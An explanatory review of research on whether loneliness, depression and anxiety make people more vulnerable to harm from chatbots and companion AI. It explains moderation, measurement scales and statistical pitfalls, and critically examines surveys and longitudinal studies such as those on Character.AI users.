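# Loneliness, depression and anxiety as moderators of harm from conversational AI

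## What it would mean for loneliness, depression or anxiety to raise the risk

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. The best known are general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people also turn to for company or support. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI exist mainly for friendship, romance or emotional company. Therapy chatbots deliver a psychological treatment, often cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Some users of each kind are lonely, depressed or anxious. Psychologists call depression and anxiety internalizing conditions, meaning problems that people turn inward rather than act out against others. Loneliness is not a disorder, but researchers often study it with them.

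Loneliness, depression or anxiety would raise the risk from chatbots only if the same use did more harm to people with these traits than to others. Statisticians call a trait that changes the size or direction of an effect a moderator, so these traits would also be moderators if chatbots did such people more good. Moderation is easy to confuse with two other possibilities. Distressed people may use chatbots more, which would be a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use and helped cause it. Heavy use may also make people worse, whoever they are. Neither would show that an hour with a chatbot does more damage to a lonely person than to a sociable one.

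### The conditions and their scales

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections. People can have either without the other. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared loneliness among 2,182 older Americans with outward signs of isolation, such as being unmarried, and found that no single sign accounted for more than 5% of the variation in loneliness.

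Much loneliness research relies on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. The revised version has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can turn to", which respondents rate from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements, then add up the ratings. Twenty statements are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three questions about how often people lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Scores on the short scale run from 3 to 9, and in a Chicago sample of 229 people they correlated at .82 with scores on the full scale. Studies such as *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* use an eight-item version with totals from 8 to 32. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial of ChatGPT use, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025)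 scored the eight-item version from 1 to 4 instead.

For isolation, researchers can use the Lubben Social Network Scale. On its six-question short form, respondents report how many relatives and, separately, how many friends they see or hear from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. In the version reproduced in Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale*, each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more), for a total out of 30. Higher scores mean more contact and support, unlike on the loneliness scales, where higher scores are worse. A total below 12 counts as isolation, which according to *Social factors and the prevalence of social isolation* means that a person has, on average, fewer than two people for each kind of contact or support. Lubben, Iliffe and colleagues (2006), in *Performance of an abbreviated version of the Lubben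 Social Network Scale*, applied this cut-off to older people and classed 20% of those in Hamburg, 15% in London and 11% in Solothurn as at risk. Because the scale measures monthly contact and the number of close ties, a study lasting a few weeks can easily miss a change that a person's friends would already have noticed.

WHO's *Depression* defines depression as low mood or a loss of pleasure or interest that lasts most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. The common questionnaire is the PHQ-9, the depression part of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Patients rate how often they had each of the nine symptoms in the American diagnostic manual over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set thresholds at 5, 10, 15 and 20 out of 27 for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. They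 checked the scores of 580 clinic patients against interviews by mental health professionals who had not seen the scores. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or more, and 88% of the others scored less. But only 41 of the 580 had major depression, so most of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more did not have it. Of those 103, 36 had major depression and another 34 had a lesser depressive disorder. When a chatbot study describes people as "depressed" because of a questionnaire score, they are usually people with many symptoms, and a good share of them would not get the diagnosis.

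Anxiety disorders involve fear and worry that are intense, excessive and hard to control, according to WHO's *Anxiety disorders* (2025). The GAD-7, a scale for generalized anxiety disorder, works like the PHQ-9 but has seven questions and a maximum score of 21. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) recommended a cut-off of 10. *Screening for anxiety disorders with the GAD-7 and GAD-2* (2016), which pooled 12 samples, found acceptable accuracy at 8. In the clinics where Spitzer and colleagues worked, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 would have raised the share of patients counted as anxious from 23% to 29%. Surveys with limited space often use the GAD-2, which has only the two core questions, on feeling nervous and on being unable to stop worrying. It also performed well as a screen for four anxiety disorders in *Anxiety disorders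 in primary care* (2007).

Loneliness, depression and anxiety tend to occur together. Anxiety and depression scores correlated at .75 among the patients studied by Spitzer and colleagues, although 99 of the 169 patients with severe anxiety did not have severe depression. In the American survey by Hughes and colleagues, loneliness and depressive symptoms correlated at .48. If a study measures only depression and finds that chatbots affect depressed people differently, loneliness or anxiety may therefore be responsible for the difference.

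### Four kinds of harm

The obvious harm is worse symptoms, meaning that a person scores higher on one of these scales than they would have without the chatbot. Another harm is emotional dependence, which means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it. Someone can become dependent on a chatbot while feeling less lonely, so Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence separately. They also took separate measures of contact with other people and of problematic use, their term for compulsive use with bad consequences. Less human contact is itself a harm if friendships matter beyond the feelings they produce. It may also be an early sign of loneliness.

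Forgone benefit is the harm that questionnaires detect least well. WHO reports that highly effective treatments for anxiety disorders exist, but only about one in four people with such a disorder gets treatment. A woman's GAD-7 score might stay at 12 for a year while she talks to a chatbot every night. Her score would show no harm, but if the chatbot kept her from a therapist who would have lowered it to 6, she lost a substantial benefit. She lost no such benefit if no therapist was available. Rules that keep people away from chatbots can also deprive lonely people of some help. A trait can moderate one of these outcomes without affecting the others, or worsen one and improve another, so a claim that it raises risk is meaningless unless it specifies the outcome.

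### The model and an invented example

A standard way to write moderation down is a regression equation with a product in it:

Y = a + b·use + c·trait + d·(use × trait)

Y is the outcome, say a loneliness score at the end of a study. Let use be 1 for people who use a chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and let trait be 1 for people who were lonely at the start and 0 for the rest. Then a is the average score of non-users who were not lonely, and c is how much higher lonely non-users score. Use changes the score by b for people who were not lonely and by b + d for people who were. The difference between these effects, d, is the only term that measures moderation. When use is a dose, such as minutes a day, b and d become changes per minute.

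Andrew Gelman (2023) points out in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that with 0-and-1 coding, b is the effect in the group coded 0. It is easy to misread it as the average effect. A reader commenting on his post describes a study of patient safety in hospitals, with a coefficient of about +1 for leadership and about −1 for the product of leadership and large hospital size. The researchers concluded that leadership matters in general, but more in small hospitals. Their coefficients actually meant that it made a difference only in small hospitals.

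In an invented population of 1,000 people, half are lonely. Before any effect of chatbot use, the lonely people score 3.0 on the 1-to-4 scale and the others score 1.8. Half of the lonely people use chatbots, but only a fifth of the others do. The table gives the average scores if use has no effect, if it adds 0.2 to lonely users' scores only, and if it adds 0.2 to every user's score.

| | People | No effect | Adds 0.2 for the lonely only | Adds 0.2 for everyone |
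|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely users | 250 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Lonely non-users | 250 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Other users | 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Other non-users | 400 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| All users | 350 | 2.66 | 2.80 | 2.86 |
| All non-users | 650 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| b | | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d | | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness, users are on average 0.40 points lonelier than non-users, because 71% of users come from the lonely half and only 38% of non-users do. A survey that compared the two averages would find a real and sizeable link between chatbot use and loneliness, even though chatbots caused none of it. Moderation widens the gap to 0.54, but harm that falls equally on all users widens it to 0.60, so a bigger gap is not evidence of moderation. Detecting moderation requires comparing users with non-users within each group, where d appears as a 0.2-point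 gap between lonely users and lonely non-users, with no gap between the other users and non-users.

In the last column, d is 0 and lonely people are no more susceptible than anyone else, yet they make up 250 of the 350 people whom chatbot use has made worse. A company or regulator could reasonably direct help towards lonely users for that reason alone. But this would be a reason to make chatbots safer for everybody, and it would not support the idea that a chatbot safe for most people is dangerous for lonely people.

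Real surveys are harder to interpret than the table because "lonely" covers a wide range. Suppose that the loneliest people in the lonely group take up chatbots, and that they scored 3.2 before they used one. The figures would look exactly like those in the moderation column, even though chatbot use had no effect. Splitting people by a trait removes selection between the groups but not within them. Random assignment removes both, provided that researchers assign chatbot use itself and measure the trait beforehand. In many trials, they assign the kind of chatbot or the topic of conversation and let participants decide how long to talk, so selection can again affect any comparison of heavy and light users.

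### Why studies miss moderation, or find it where there is none

Even a well-run trial has trouble estimating d. Gelman gives the arithmetic for a trial of N people in which half get the treatment and two equal groups differ in some trait. The average effect is estimated by comparing the treated and untreated halves. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of scores within a group. The interaction, d, is a difference between two differences, so estimating it involves four groups of N/4 people, and its standard error is 4σ/√N. This is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as reliably as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample if the two are the same size, and sixteen times if the interaction is half as large.

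In the invented example, let σ be 0.5. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For that, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors. They therefore need 196 people to detect an average effect of 0.2, 784 to detect an interaction of 0.2, and 3,136 to detect an interaction of 0.1.

A trial with 80% power for its average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. It will miss the interaction nine times in ten, and the result will be misread as evidence that loneliness made no difference. A significant result is arguably worse, because in Gelman's simulation the estimates that reach significance under these conditions are on average more than three times too large. Such low power is normal in psychology. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found that across 159 studies from influential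 journals, the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

The factor of sixteen assumes that moderators usually increase or reduce an effect by a moderate amount. Larger differences between groups are easier to detect. If chatbots added 0.2 to the scores of lonely people and had no effect on everyone else, the average effect in a balanced trial would be 0.1 and the interaction 0.2, and 784 people would be enough to detect either. If chatbots made lonely people lonelier by 0.2 and everyone else less lonely by 0.2, the average effect would be zero, but 196 people would be enough to detect the interaction of 0.4. A null result from a few hundred people is therefore decent evidence against a complete reversal between groups, but hardly any evidence against a modest difference in susceptibility.

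Instead of testing d, some researchers conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists this among the reasons why so many interaction studies seem to work. Suppose use raises loneliness by 0.20 among the lonely and by 0.12 among the others, each with a standard error of 0.09. Only the 0.20 is significant, but the difference between the groups is 0.08 with a standard error of about 0.13, which is well within the range of chance.

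Regression to the mean can also produce false moderation. Any score reflects partly a lasting trait and partly the week the person is having, so a researcher who selects high scorers will include many people who are having a bad week. Most of them will score lower next time, whatever happens in between. Hughes and colleagues cite a correlation of .73 between loneliness scores a year apart. In the invented population, the overall average is 2.4. If the average and the spread stay the same, the lonely group, at 3.0, should score about 2.4 + 0.73 × 0.6 = 2.84 a year later, and the others should rise from 1.8 to 1.96. If everyone had used a chatbot that year and it had no effect, a before-and-after comparison would still seem to show that it helped the lonely and hurt everyone else, an apparent moderation of 0.32 points.

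PHQ-9 scores taken within 48 hours of each other correlated at .84 in the study by Kroenke and colleagues, so some drift towards the average can occur even within two days. The drift is largest when people start using a chatbot because they feel unusually low, since they would probably have felt better soon anyway. A randomly chosen comparison group without the chatbot corrects for this, because the lonely people in it drift back towards the average just as far.

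### Compensation, displacement and differential susceptibility

Theories from earlier research on the internet and other media predict different signs for d. When loneliness is the outcome and isolation is the trait, a positive d means that isolated people fare worse than others from the same use, and a negative d means that they fare better.

According to the social compensation hypothesis, people with few friends gain the most from going online because they find company there that they lack elsewhere, while sociable people gain little. This makes d negative. The similarly named idea of compensatory use is that people go online to cope with distress or unmet social needs. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, apply that idea to chatbots, which offer immediate, nonjudgmental company at any hour without the social risks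 of talking to people. But compensatory use is an account of why people start. It implies that distressed people will use chatbots more, as surveys of chatbot users often find, but not whether they will be better off afterwards.

The opposing idea, displacement, is that time online replaces time with people. Robert Kraut and colleagues tested it in *Internet Paradox* (1998), a famous early study that followed 169 people in 73 households through their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families and became lonelier and more depressed. Nagata and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots, suggesting that heavy reliance on artificial support could leave young people with less human contact and less practice at coping.

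In its plain form, though, displacement is a claim about b, because it says that everyone who gives up company for a screen loses by it. It implies that isolated people lose most only if contact is worth more to people who have little of it, so that losing one of two weekly conversations hurts more than losing one of twenty. That is plausible, but someone with almost no social life may also have almost nothing for a chatbot to displace. Sociable people would then have more to lose, and d would be negative, as it would be under compensation. A trial that measured only loneliness could not distinguish these two explanations for a negative d. A trial that also measured human contact could, because displacement works through a fall in contact and compensation does not need one.

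In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and colleagues reported that the harms had largely faded among the people they first studied. In a new sample, internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and with worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The pattern became known as "the rich get richer". It makes d positive, which is the sign that worries people about chatbots, but displacement isn't needed to explain it, because sociable people may simply be better at using a new tool to find more company.

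Unlike all of these, differential susceptibility allows the sign to change. The term comes from developmental psychology, where it refers to children who do worse than others in a harsh home and better than others in a good one. An ordinary theory of vulnerability covers only the worse outcomes. Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter brought the idea to media research in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (2013), which proposes that disposition, stage of development and social surroundings make some people respond more than others. Applied to chatbots, it would mean that a depressed user gains more than others from a well-designed chatbot and loses more than others from a badly designed one. The average effect could then be close to zero even if many individuals changed a great deal. Because d would be negative for one product and positive for another, a trial of a single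 chatbot could not reveal the pattern.

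## Surveys of depression, loneliness and chatbot use, and which comes first

In April and May 2025, 20,847 American adults reported in an internet survey how often they used artificial intelligence and completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored out of 27. About one in ten used AI at least daily, and half of those used it several times a day. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) compared their scores with those of people who never used AI, adjusting for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and whether people lived in a city. Daily users scored 1.08 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). These differences are small, about a sixth and an eighth of the 6.7-point standard deviation in individual scores.

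If AI use caused the symptoms, the most frequent users should score worst, but they did not. This is only weak evidence against a simple effect of dose, measured here as frequency of use, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. People who open an AI tool many times a day may also be using it mostly for work.

Perlis and colleagues also counted the people who scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate depression. The odds of reaching it were 1.29 times as high for daily users as for everyone else. The difference in risk was somewhat smaller. In the raw figures, 32% of daily users and 26% of other people reached the threshold, so daily users were about a quarter more likely to reach it.

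A raw odds ratio is also the same whichever of the two traits is treated as the outcome. From the same counts, about 12.5% of people above the depression threshold used AI daily, compared with about 9.5% of people below it. The whole result would appear if people who were already depressed were slightly more likely to take up AI, just as selection alone made users lonelier than non-users in the previous section's invented population. Perlis and colleagues call their findings "equally consistent with greater depressive symptoms precipitating greater AI use". They adjusted for daily users being younger, richer and better educated than other people, but could not rule out differences in psychiatric history.

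Anxiety followed the same pattern as depression. Daily users averaged 1.8 on the two-question GAD-2, which runs from 0 to 6, compared with 1.6 for other people, and daily use was still associated with anxiety after adjustment. Irritability was also higher among daily users.

Perlis and colleagues found that personal use was associated with slightly higher depression scores (0.31 points), while use for work or school had no significant association. This does not establish that personal use is more harmful. "Personal" covers everything from finding recipes to romance, and the difference between the significant and null results may be due to chance. Only 707 respondents used AI for school, too few to reliably detect an association as small as 0.31 points.

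Perlis and colleagues also adjusted for social media use, since heavy AI users might simply be people who spend a lot of time online. The results barely changed. This was to be expected, because the correlation between AI use and social media use was 0.00, so social media use as measured could not explain a link with AI use. The lack of correlation is a little surprising, since young people tend to do more of both. Only a fifth of the sample reported daily social media use, which looks low for American adults, so the measure may not have captured online habits very well.

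The abstract describes the link with depression as particularly strong among younger users, which is misleading. The link did vary with age in a formal test, but it was significant at ages 25 to 44 (1.22 points) and 45 to 64 (1.38 points), not at 18 to 24 or from 65 upwards. The odds ratio for at least moderate depression was highest among people aged 45 to 64, at 1.54. The sample included only 214 daily users aged 18 to 24, compared with 1,159 aged 25 to 44, so a link among the youngest adults could easily have gone undetected. Still, the survey provides little support for restricting young people's use of chatbots.

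Nor does it bear directly on whether depression makes people more susceptible, because Perlis and colleagues measured depression only once, as the outcome.

### Purpose and frequency

In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) surveyed 3,283 university students, most of them in Guangxi in southern China, and found no association between how often they used AI for study or work and their depressive symptoms. Students one standard deviation higher in frequency had symptoms only 0.016 standard deviations lower (standardized coefficient −0.016). This result applies mainly to frequent users. The average student scored 4.27 on a frequency scale from 1 to 5, so nearly everyone used AI often and there was little variation in frequency to compare with symptoms.

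The students also ticked which of eight purposes they used AI for. Those who used it to search for information (coefficient −0.089), translate (−0.058) or make creative work (−0.048) had fewer depressive symptoms. Those who used it for writing assistance (0.060), programming (0.057) or chat and emotional companionship (0.039) had more. The 19% who ticked companionship scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on depressive symptoms than similar students who did not.

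Purpose therefore mattered more than frequency, but it still explained little of the variation in symptoms. Frequency and background characteristics together explained 3.8%, and adding the eight purposes raised this to 5.9%. Essay-writing and programming had slightly larger coefficients than companionship, which does not fit well with the idea that companionship is the worrying use. Perhaps students who are struggling hand over more of their coursework, in which case the link with writing assistance would also be a selection effect.

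Depressed students seem to turn to chatbots for company in particular. In *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked 1,379 Chinese students how often they used chatbots for learning and, separately, for companionship. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 correlated at .170 with companionship use and at only .023 with learning, while loneliness correlated at .190 with companionship use. These relationships are weak, with depression accounting for only about 3% of the variation in companionship use. The link with depression was stronger among students who credited chatbots with thoughts and feelings. This is a kind of moderation, but it concerns who turns to chatbots, not how chatbots then affect them.

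Lai and colleagues interpret their results to mean that depression makes students lonely and that loneliness leads them to use chatbots. In their statistical model, loneliness accounted for about half of the link between depression and companionship use, but they assumed this order and did not test it. Perlis and colleagues instead modelled depression as the outcome. Both studies used answers from a single occasion, so their correlations can't show whether depression or chatbot use came first.

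Among regular users of companion chatbots, the amount of use may not matter much for loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 such users and built a model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not.

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, found the opposite relationship in a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI for companionship. Among people with average levels of human contact and support, users scored 1.2 points lower than non-users on the three-question loneliness scale. Chen and colleagues also tested for moderation, which few surveys do, using the Lubben scale of contact with relatives and friends.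 The gap was 1.6 points for people at the lower quartile of human connection and 0.7 points for those at the upper quartile. With isolation as the trait, d is negative, as social compensation predicts.

A difference of 1.6 points on a scale that spans only six is suspiciously large for an effect of chatbot use. Isolated older people who use chatbots probably differ in other ways from those who don't. They may have more energy, or a relative who visits and set up the app. Chen and colleagues adjusted for health and digital circumstances, but such differences are hard to adjust for fully, and they can look like moderation if users and non-users differ more among isolated people than among others.

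Survey questions about purpose have their own weakness, because people do not always know in advance what a conversation will be for. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, give the example of a worker who asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about a colleague. They cite a nationally representative American survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Lonely people were overrepresented among them, but the habit was common across the population. A student who ticks "writing assistance" may therefore also be getting some comfort, which the surveys would count as work.

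### Social anxiety and dependence

People who fear being judged have a particular reason to prefer talking to a chatbot. Shen, Liu and Yan (2026), in *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China and found a correlation of .623 between social anxiety and dependence on chatbots. This correlation is far larger than any of those above for depression or loneliness.

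Some of its size probably comes from the method, because respondents rated themselves on every scale in one sitting with the same seven-point answers, and a single factor accounted for 46% of the variation across all the questions. The dependence scale covers reliance on chatbots for information and everyday decisions as well as emotional support, and Shen and colleagues warn against treating a high score as addiction or harm. Once they took social anxiety into account, dependence had only a small link (a standardized coefficient of −0.126) with lower resilience, the ability to recover from setbacks.

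The link between social anxiety and dependence on chatbots was weaker among people with more support from family and friends. The difference was statistically significant but tiny. Accounting for it raised the share of variation in dependence that the model explained by 0.7 percentage points.

To assess susceptibility, it would help to know whether an hour of conversation creates more dependence in an anxious person than in a relaxed one. Shen and colleagues recorded daily time with chatbots but left it out of their models because they considered time and dependence related aspects of the same engagement. The correlation they found between anxiety and dependence could therefore mean that anxious people spend more time with chatbots, that they become more reliant in the same amount of time, or that reliance makes people more anxious.

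Cao and colleagues measured something closer to emotional dependence by asking students whether they agreed with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious". Of their measures of AI use, agreement with this statement was the most strongly correlated with depressive symptoms, with a coefficient of 0.235. Once they included it along with students' competence and knowledge of AI, the link between companionship use and depressive symptoms faded. Among the older users in Guangzhou, those who were more emotionally dependent were also lonelier, although companionship users as a group were less lonely than non-users. The student result needs caution because an anxious person is likely to agree with almost any statement that contains "I feel anxious". Even so, both surveys suggest that distress at being without a chatbot is a better marker of trouble than frequency of use.

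### How a cross-lagged study works

Asking the same people again some months later gives a better chance of finding out which comes first. The usual method is a cross-lagged analysis. In its simplest form, researchers measure loneliness and chatbot use in January and again in May, and fit two equations:

loneliness in May = p·(loneliness in January) + q·(use in January)

use in May = r·(use in January) + s·(loneliness in January)

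The terms p and r account for people mostly staying as they are. The terms q and s cross from one variable to the other, and both can be positive at once. Suppose two women are equally lonely in January, but only one uses a chatbot for company. If the user tends to be lonelier than the other woman by May, q is positive, which fits the idea that use makes people lonely. Now suppose two men use chatbots equally in January, but one is lonelier. If the lonelier man tends to use them more than the other by May, s is positive, which is a selection effect.

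This is better than a single survey because loneliness in May cannot have caused chatbot use in January. But it is not an experiment, so something else could explain the result. Gradually worsening depression could lead someone to use a chatbot in January and withdraw from their friends by May, and q would be positive even though the chatbot had no effect. The result also depends on how well researchers measured loneliness in January, because the comparison requires the two women to have been equally lonely then.

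### Loneliness and social chatbot use over 12 months

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults from four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that half of the 2,149 participants lived in Britain, 28% in the United States and the rest in Canada or Australia. They could answer four surveys, four months apart, and 979 completed all four. Each time, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship. Between 26% and 30% had done so at all. Participants also answered a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and completed a broader measure of social connection.

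On the single question about isolation, people who felt more isolated at one survey reported more social use of chatbots at the next, and increased use predicted more isolation four months later. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn offers an explanation for the discrepancy. She describes social connection as a stable part of how people see themselves, which she would not expect a chatbot to reshape within months. She expects "relatively subtle" changes that should appear in passing feelings of isolation. Her explanation is reasonable, and if it is right, the single question is the more sensitive measure.

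It may also be the noisier one, and in a basic cross-lagged analysis noise can create a false effect of chatbot use. Suppose use has no effect on isolation but correlates with it at .2 because isolated people seek out chatbots, and people's true isolation correlates at .8 with their true isolation four months later. If 60% of the variation in answers reflects real isolation and the rest is chance, adjusting for the first answer removes only part of the difference between users and non-users. The remainder appears as a standardized coefficient of about 0.05 for chatbot use. If 90% of the variation reflected real isolation, the false coefficient would be below 0.02. In a simple comparison of 2,000 people, anything above about 0.044 is statistically significant, so only the noisier measure would produce apparent evidence of harm.

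These invented numbers don't show that this happened in Folk and Dunn's study. But they produce the same pattern as Dunn's explanation, so we can't use the pattern to tell which explanation is right. Noise could also exaggerate the path from isolation to use, since people remember their chatbot use imperfectly. However, that path appeared with both measures, and the weak correlations in the student surveys are consistent with it. So the evidence that lonely adults turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier.

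Folk and Dunn checked some rival explanations by asking about major events that might make people both lonely and interested in chatbots, such as moving house, breaking up with a partner or becoming a parent. Hedrih reports that people who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more. Slower changes, such as worsening health, are harder to capture with a list of events. Fewer than half of the participants completed every survey. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning that they were not testing a prediction fixed in advance.

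Even if their less certain result is real, and social use of chatbots makes people feel somewhat more isolated, that effect is an average over everyone in the sample, not an estimate of d. According to the Association for Psychological Science, it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people, and Dunn calls the question urgent. The two paths together could form a spiral in which isolation leads to chatbot use and use leads to more isolation. Lonely people would then end up worse off even if d were zero, because they use chatbots more.

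Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, used a similar design in China, surveying 1,200 students three times, about eight weeks apart. Hu measured how supported students felt by chatbots rather than how much they used them. Students who felt more supported at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But students who felt more supported were also more anxious in social situations at the following survey, and social anxiety in turn predicted loneliness.

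Hu also tested whether support from family and friends made a difference. Feeling supported by chatbots significantly predicted less loneliness later among students who had plenty of this support at the start, but not among those who had little. This is closer to "the rich get richer" than to compensation, and roughly the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found among older people in Guangzhou. The results could differ because of the participants' ages, the length of follow-up, or the difference between using a chatbot and feeling supported by one.

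Neither result is reliable enough to draw conclusions from. Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which students were in which class. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so 1,200 students provide less information than 1,200 unrelated people would, and the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Hu also tried a stricter model that compares each student with their own average, which would remove lasting differences between students, but the model did not converge. A student who is always shy and always fond of chatbots can therefore still contribute to the apparent effect of one on the other.

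### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, make a stronger claim about how companion chatbots lower well-being. They report in the abstract that sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being, and that less in-person interaction mainly explained the link. They recruited 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. They measured engagement by intensity of interaction, use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters. Well-being was the average of six questions about satisfaction with life, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

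Engagement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The standardized coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04, depending on the measure, and none was significant. Engagement at the second survey was associated with lower well-being at that same survey, with a coefficient of −0.08 for intensity. The longitudinal result combines two steps: early engagement predicts later engagement, and later engagement is associated with lower well-being at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being a year earlier, which is better than relying on a single survey. But someone who became unhappy in month eleven and turned to Character.AI in month twelve would also fit this pattern.

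Their robustness check points to the same problem. They simulated levels of use at various times between the surveys by mixing the first and second measurements. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to the first measurement. If use gradually reduced well-being over the year, the first measurement should have been more strongly associated with well-being than it was.

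The claim about human contact can be tested with Zhang and colleagues' coefficients. More intense users spent less time with people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives about −0.02 for the part of the link between intensity of use and well-being that passes through human contact, which leaves −0.06. Human contact therefore accounts for less than a third of the link, and the results are similar for the other measures of engagement.

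| Measure of engagement | Through in-person contact | Remaining link | Share through contact | Share among people still using chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.02 | −0.06 | 28% | 17% |
| Companionship | −0.02 | −0.05 | 30% | 19% |
| Self-disclosure | −0.02 | −0.05 | 31% | 12% |

"Mainly explained" seems to be based on the paths through contact being statistically significant in the full sample when the remaining links were not. But a non-significant result does not show that a link is zero, and the remaining link of −0.06 is more than twice the size of the significant path. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey, the remaining links for intensity and self-disclosure were −0.11 and statistically significant.

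Even the smaller share is hard to interpret as displacement. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only at the second survey, in one question about the past week, so nobody can tell whether contact fell. Some users may have had just as little company a year earlier. Unhappy people may also avoid company. Three of the six well-being questions concern loneliness, support and belonging, so some link between well-being and human contact was almost guaranteed.

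Only 37% of the original participants returned for the second survey, mainly because many had left the recruitment platform. Those with lower well-being and less intense use were more likely to return. This makes it misleading to compare average satisfaction with life in the first survey (4.99 out of 7) with the average in the second (4.41), which leaves out nearly two-thirds of the original group. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for dropout in their main analyses. They did not test whether loneliness or earlier mental health changed the outcome, and they list both as questions for future research.

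*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI can displace human contact. In this randomized experiment, ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks saw more people and became less lonely, though their broader well-being did not improve.

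## Character.AI users with few friends

The year-long Character.AI study left open whether people with few friends fare worse than other users. The same researchers had addressed that question in an earlier survey, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using chatbots for companionship is associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who use them intensively, confide in them or lack strong human support. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI put the point about isolated people first in its article on the research, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But the coefficients in the preprint give only limited support to the claim about confiding, and almost none to the claim about people with few friends.

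### The survey and the donated conversations

Zhang and colleagues used the paid survey site Prolific to recruit Americans who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots, and 1,131 people completed the survey. Because all of them used Character.AI, the study can compare different kinds of users but cannot show whether users are better or worse off than non-users.

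The outcome was the same six-question measure of well-being as in the follow-up, averaged on a scale from 1 to 7. For companionship, the researchers had three measures:

- Participants picked their main reason for using chatbots from four options. Only 11.8%, or about 133 people, chose companionship.
- They described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, and a language model sorted the descriptions. By this measure 51.1% were companionship users, because they used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".
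- For an extra $20, 244 participants donated conversations of their choice, 4,363 sessions in all. One language model summarized each session and another classified the summary. The measure was the share of a person's sessions that involved companionship.

Human annotators mostly agreed with the models' classifications (92% for the descriptions and 93% for the sessions). The bigger weakness is that people chose whether to donate their conversations and what to leave out. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for who chose to donate but could not correct for what they left out.

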